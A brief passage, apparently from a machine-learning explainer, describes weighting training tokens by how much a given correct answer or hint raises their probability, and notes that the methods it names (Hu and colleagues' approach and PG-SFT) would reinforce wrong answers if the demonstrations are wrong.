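A token gets more weight if it makes the correct answer easier to predict. Giving the model the correct answer, "Canberra", might raise that token's probability from 0.03 to 0.9, so the correction would get almost full weight. A stray "Sydney" would get very little.

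But this works only if the outside information is right. For maths, Hu and colleagues take the final answer from the demonstrated solution, and PG-SFT takes its hint from the demonstrated action. If the demonstrator reached the wrong answer or took the wrong action, both methods will give more weight to the tokens that led to it.
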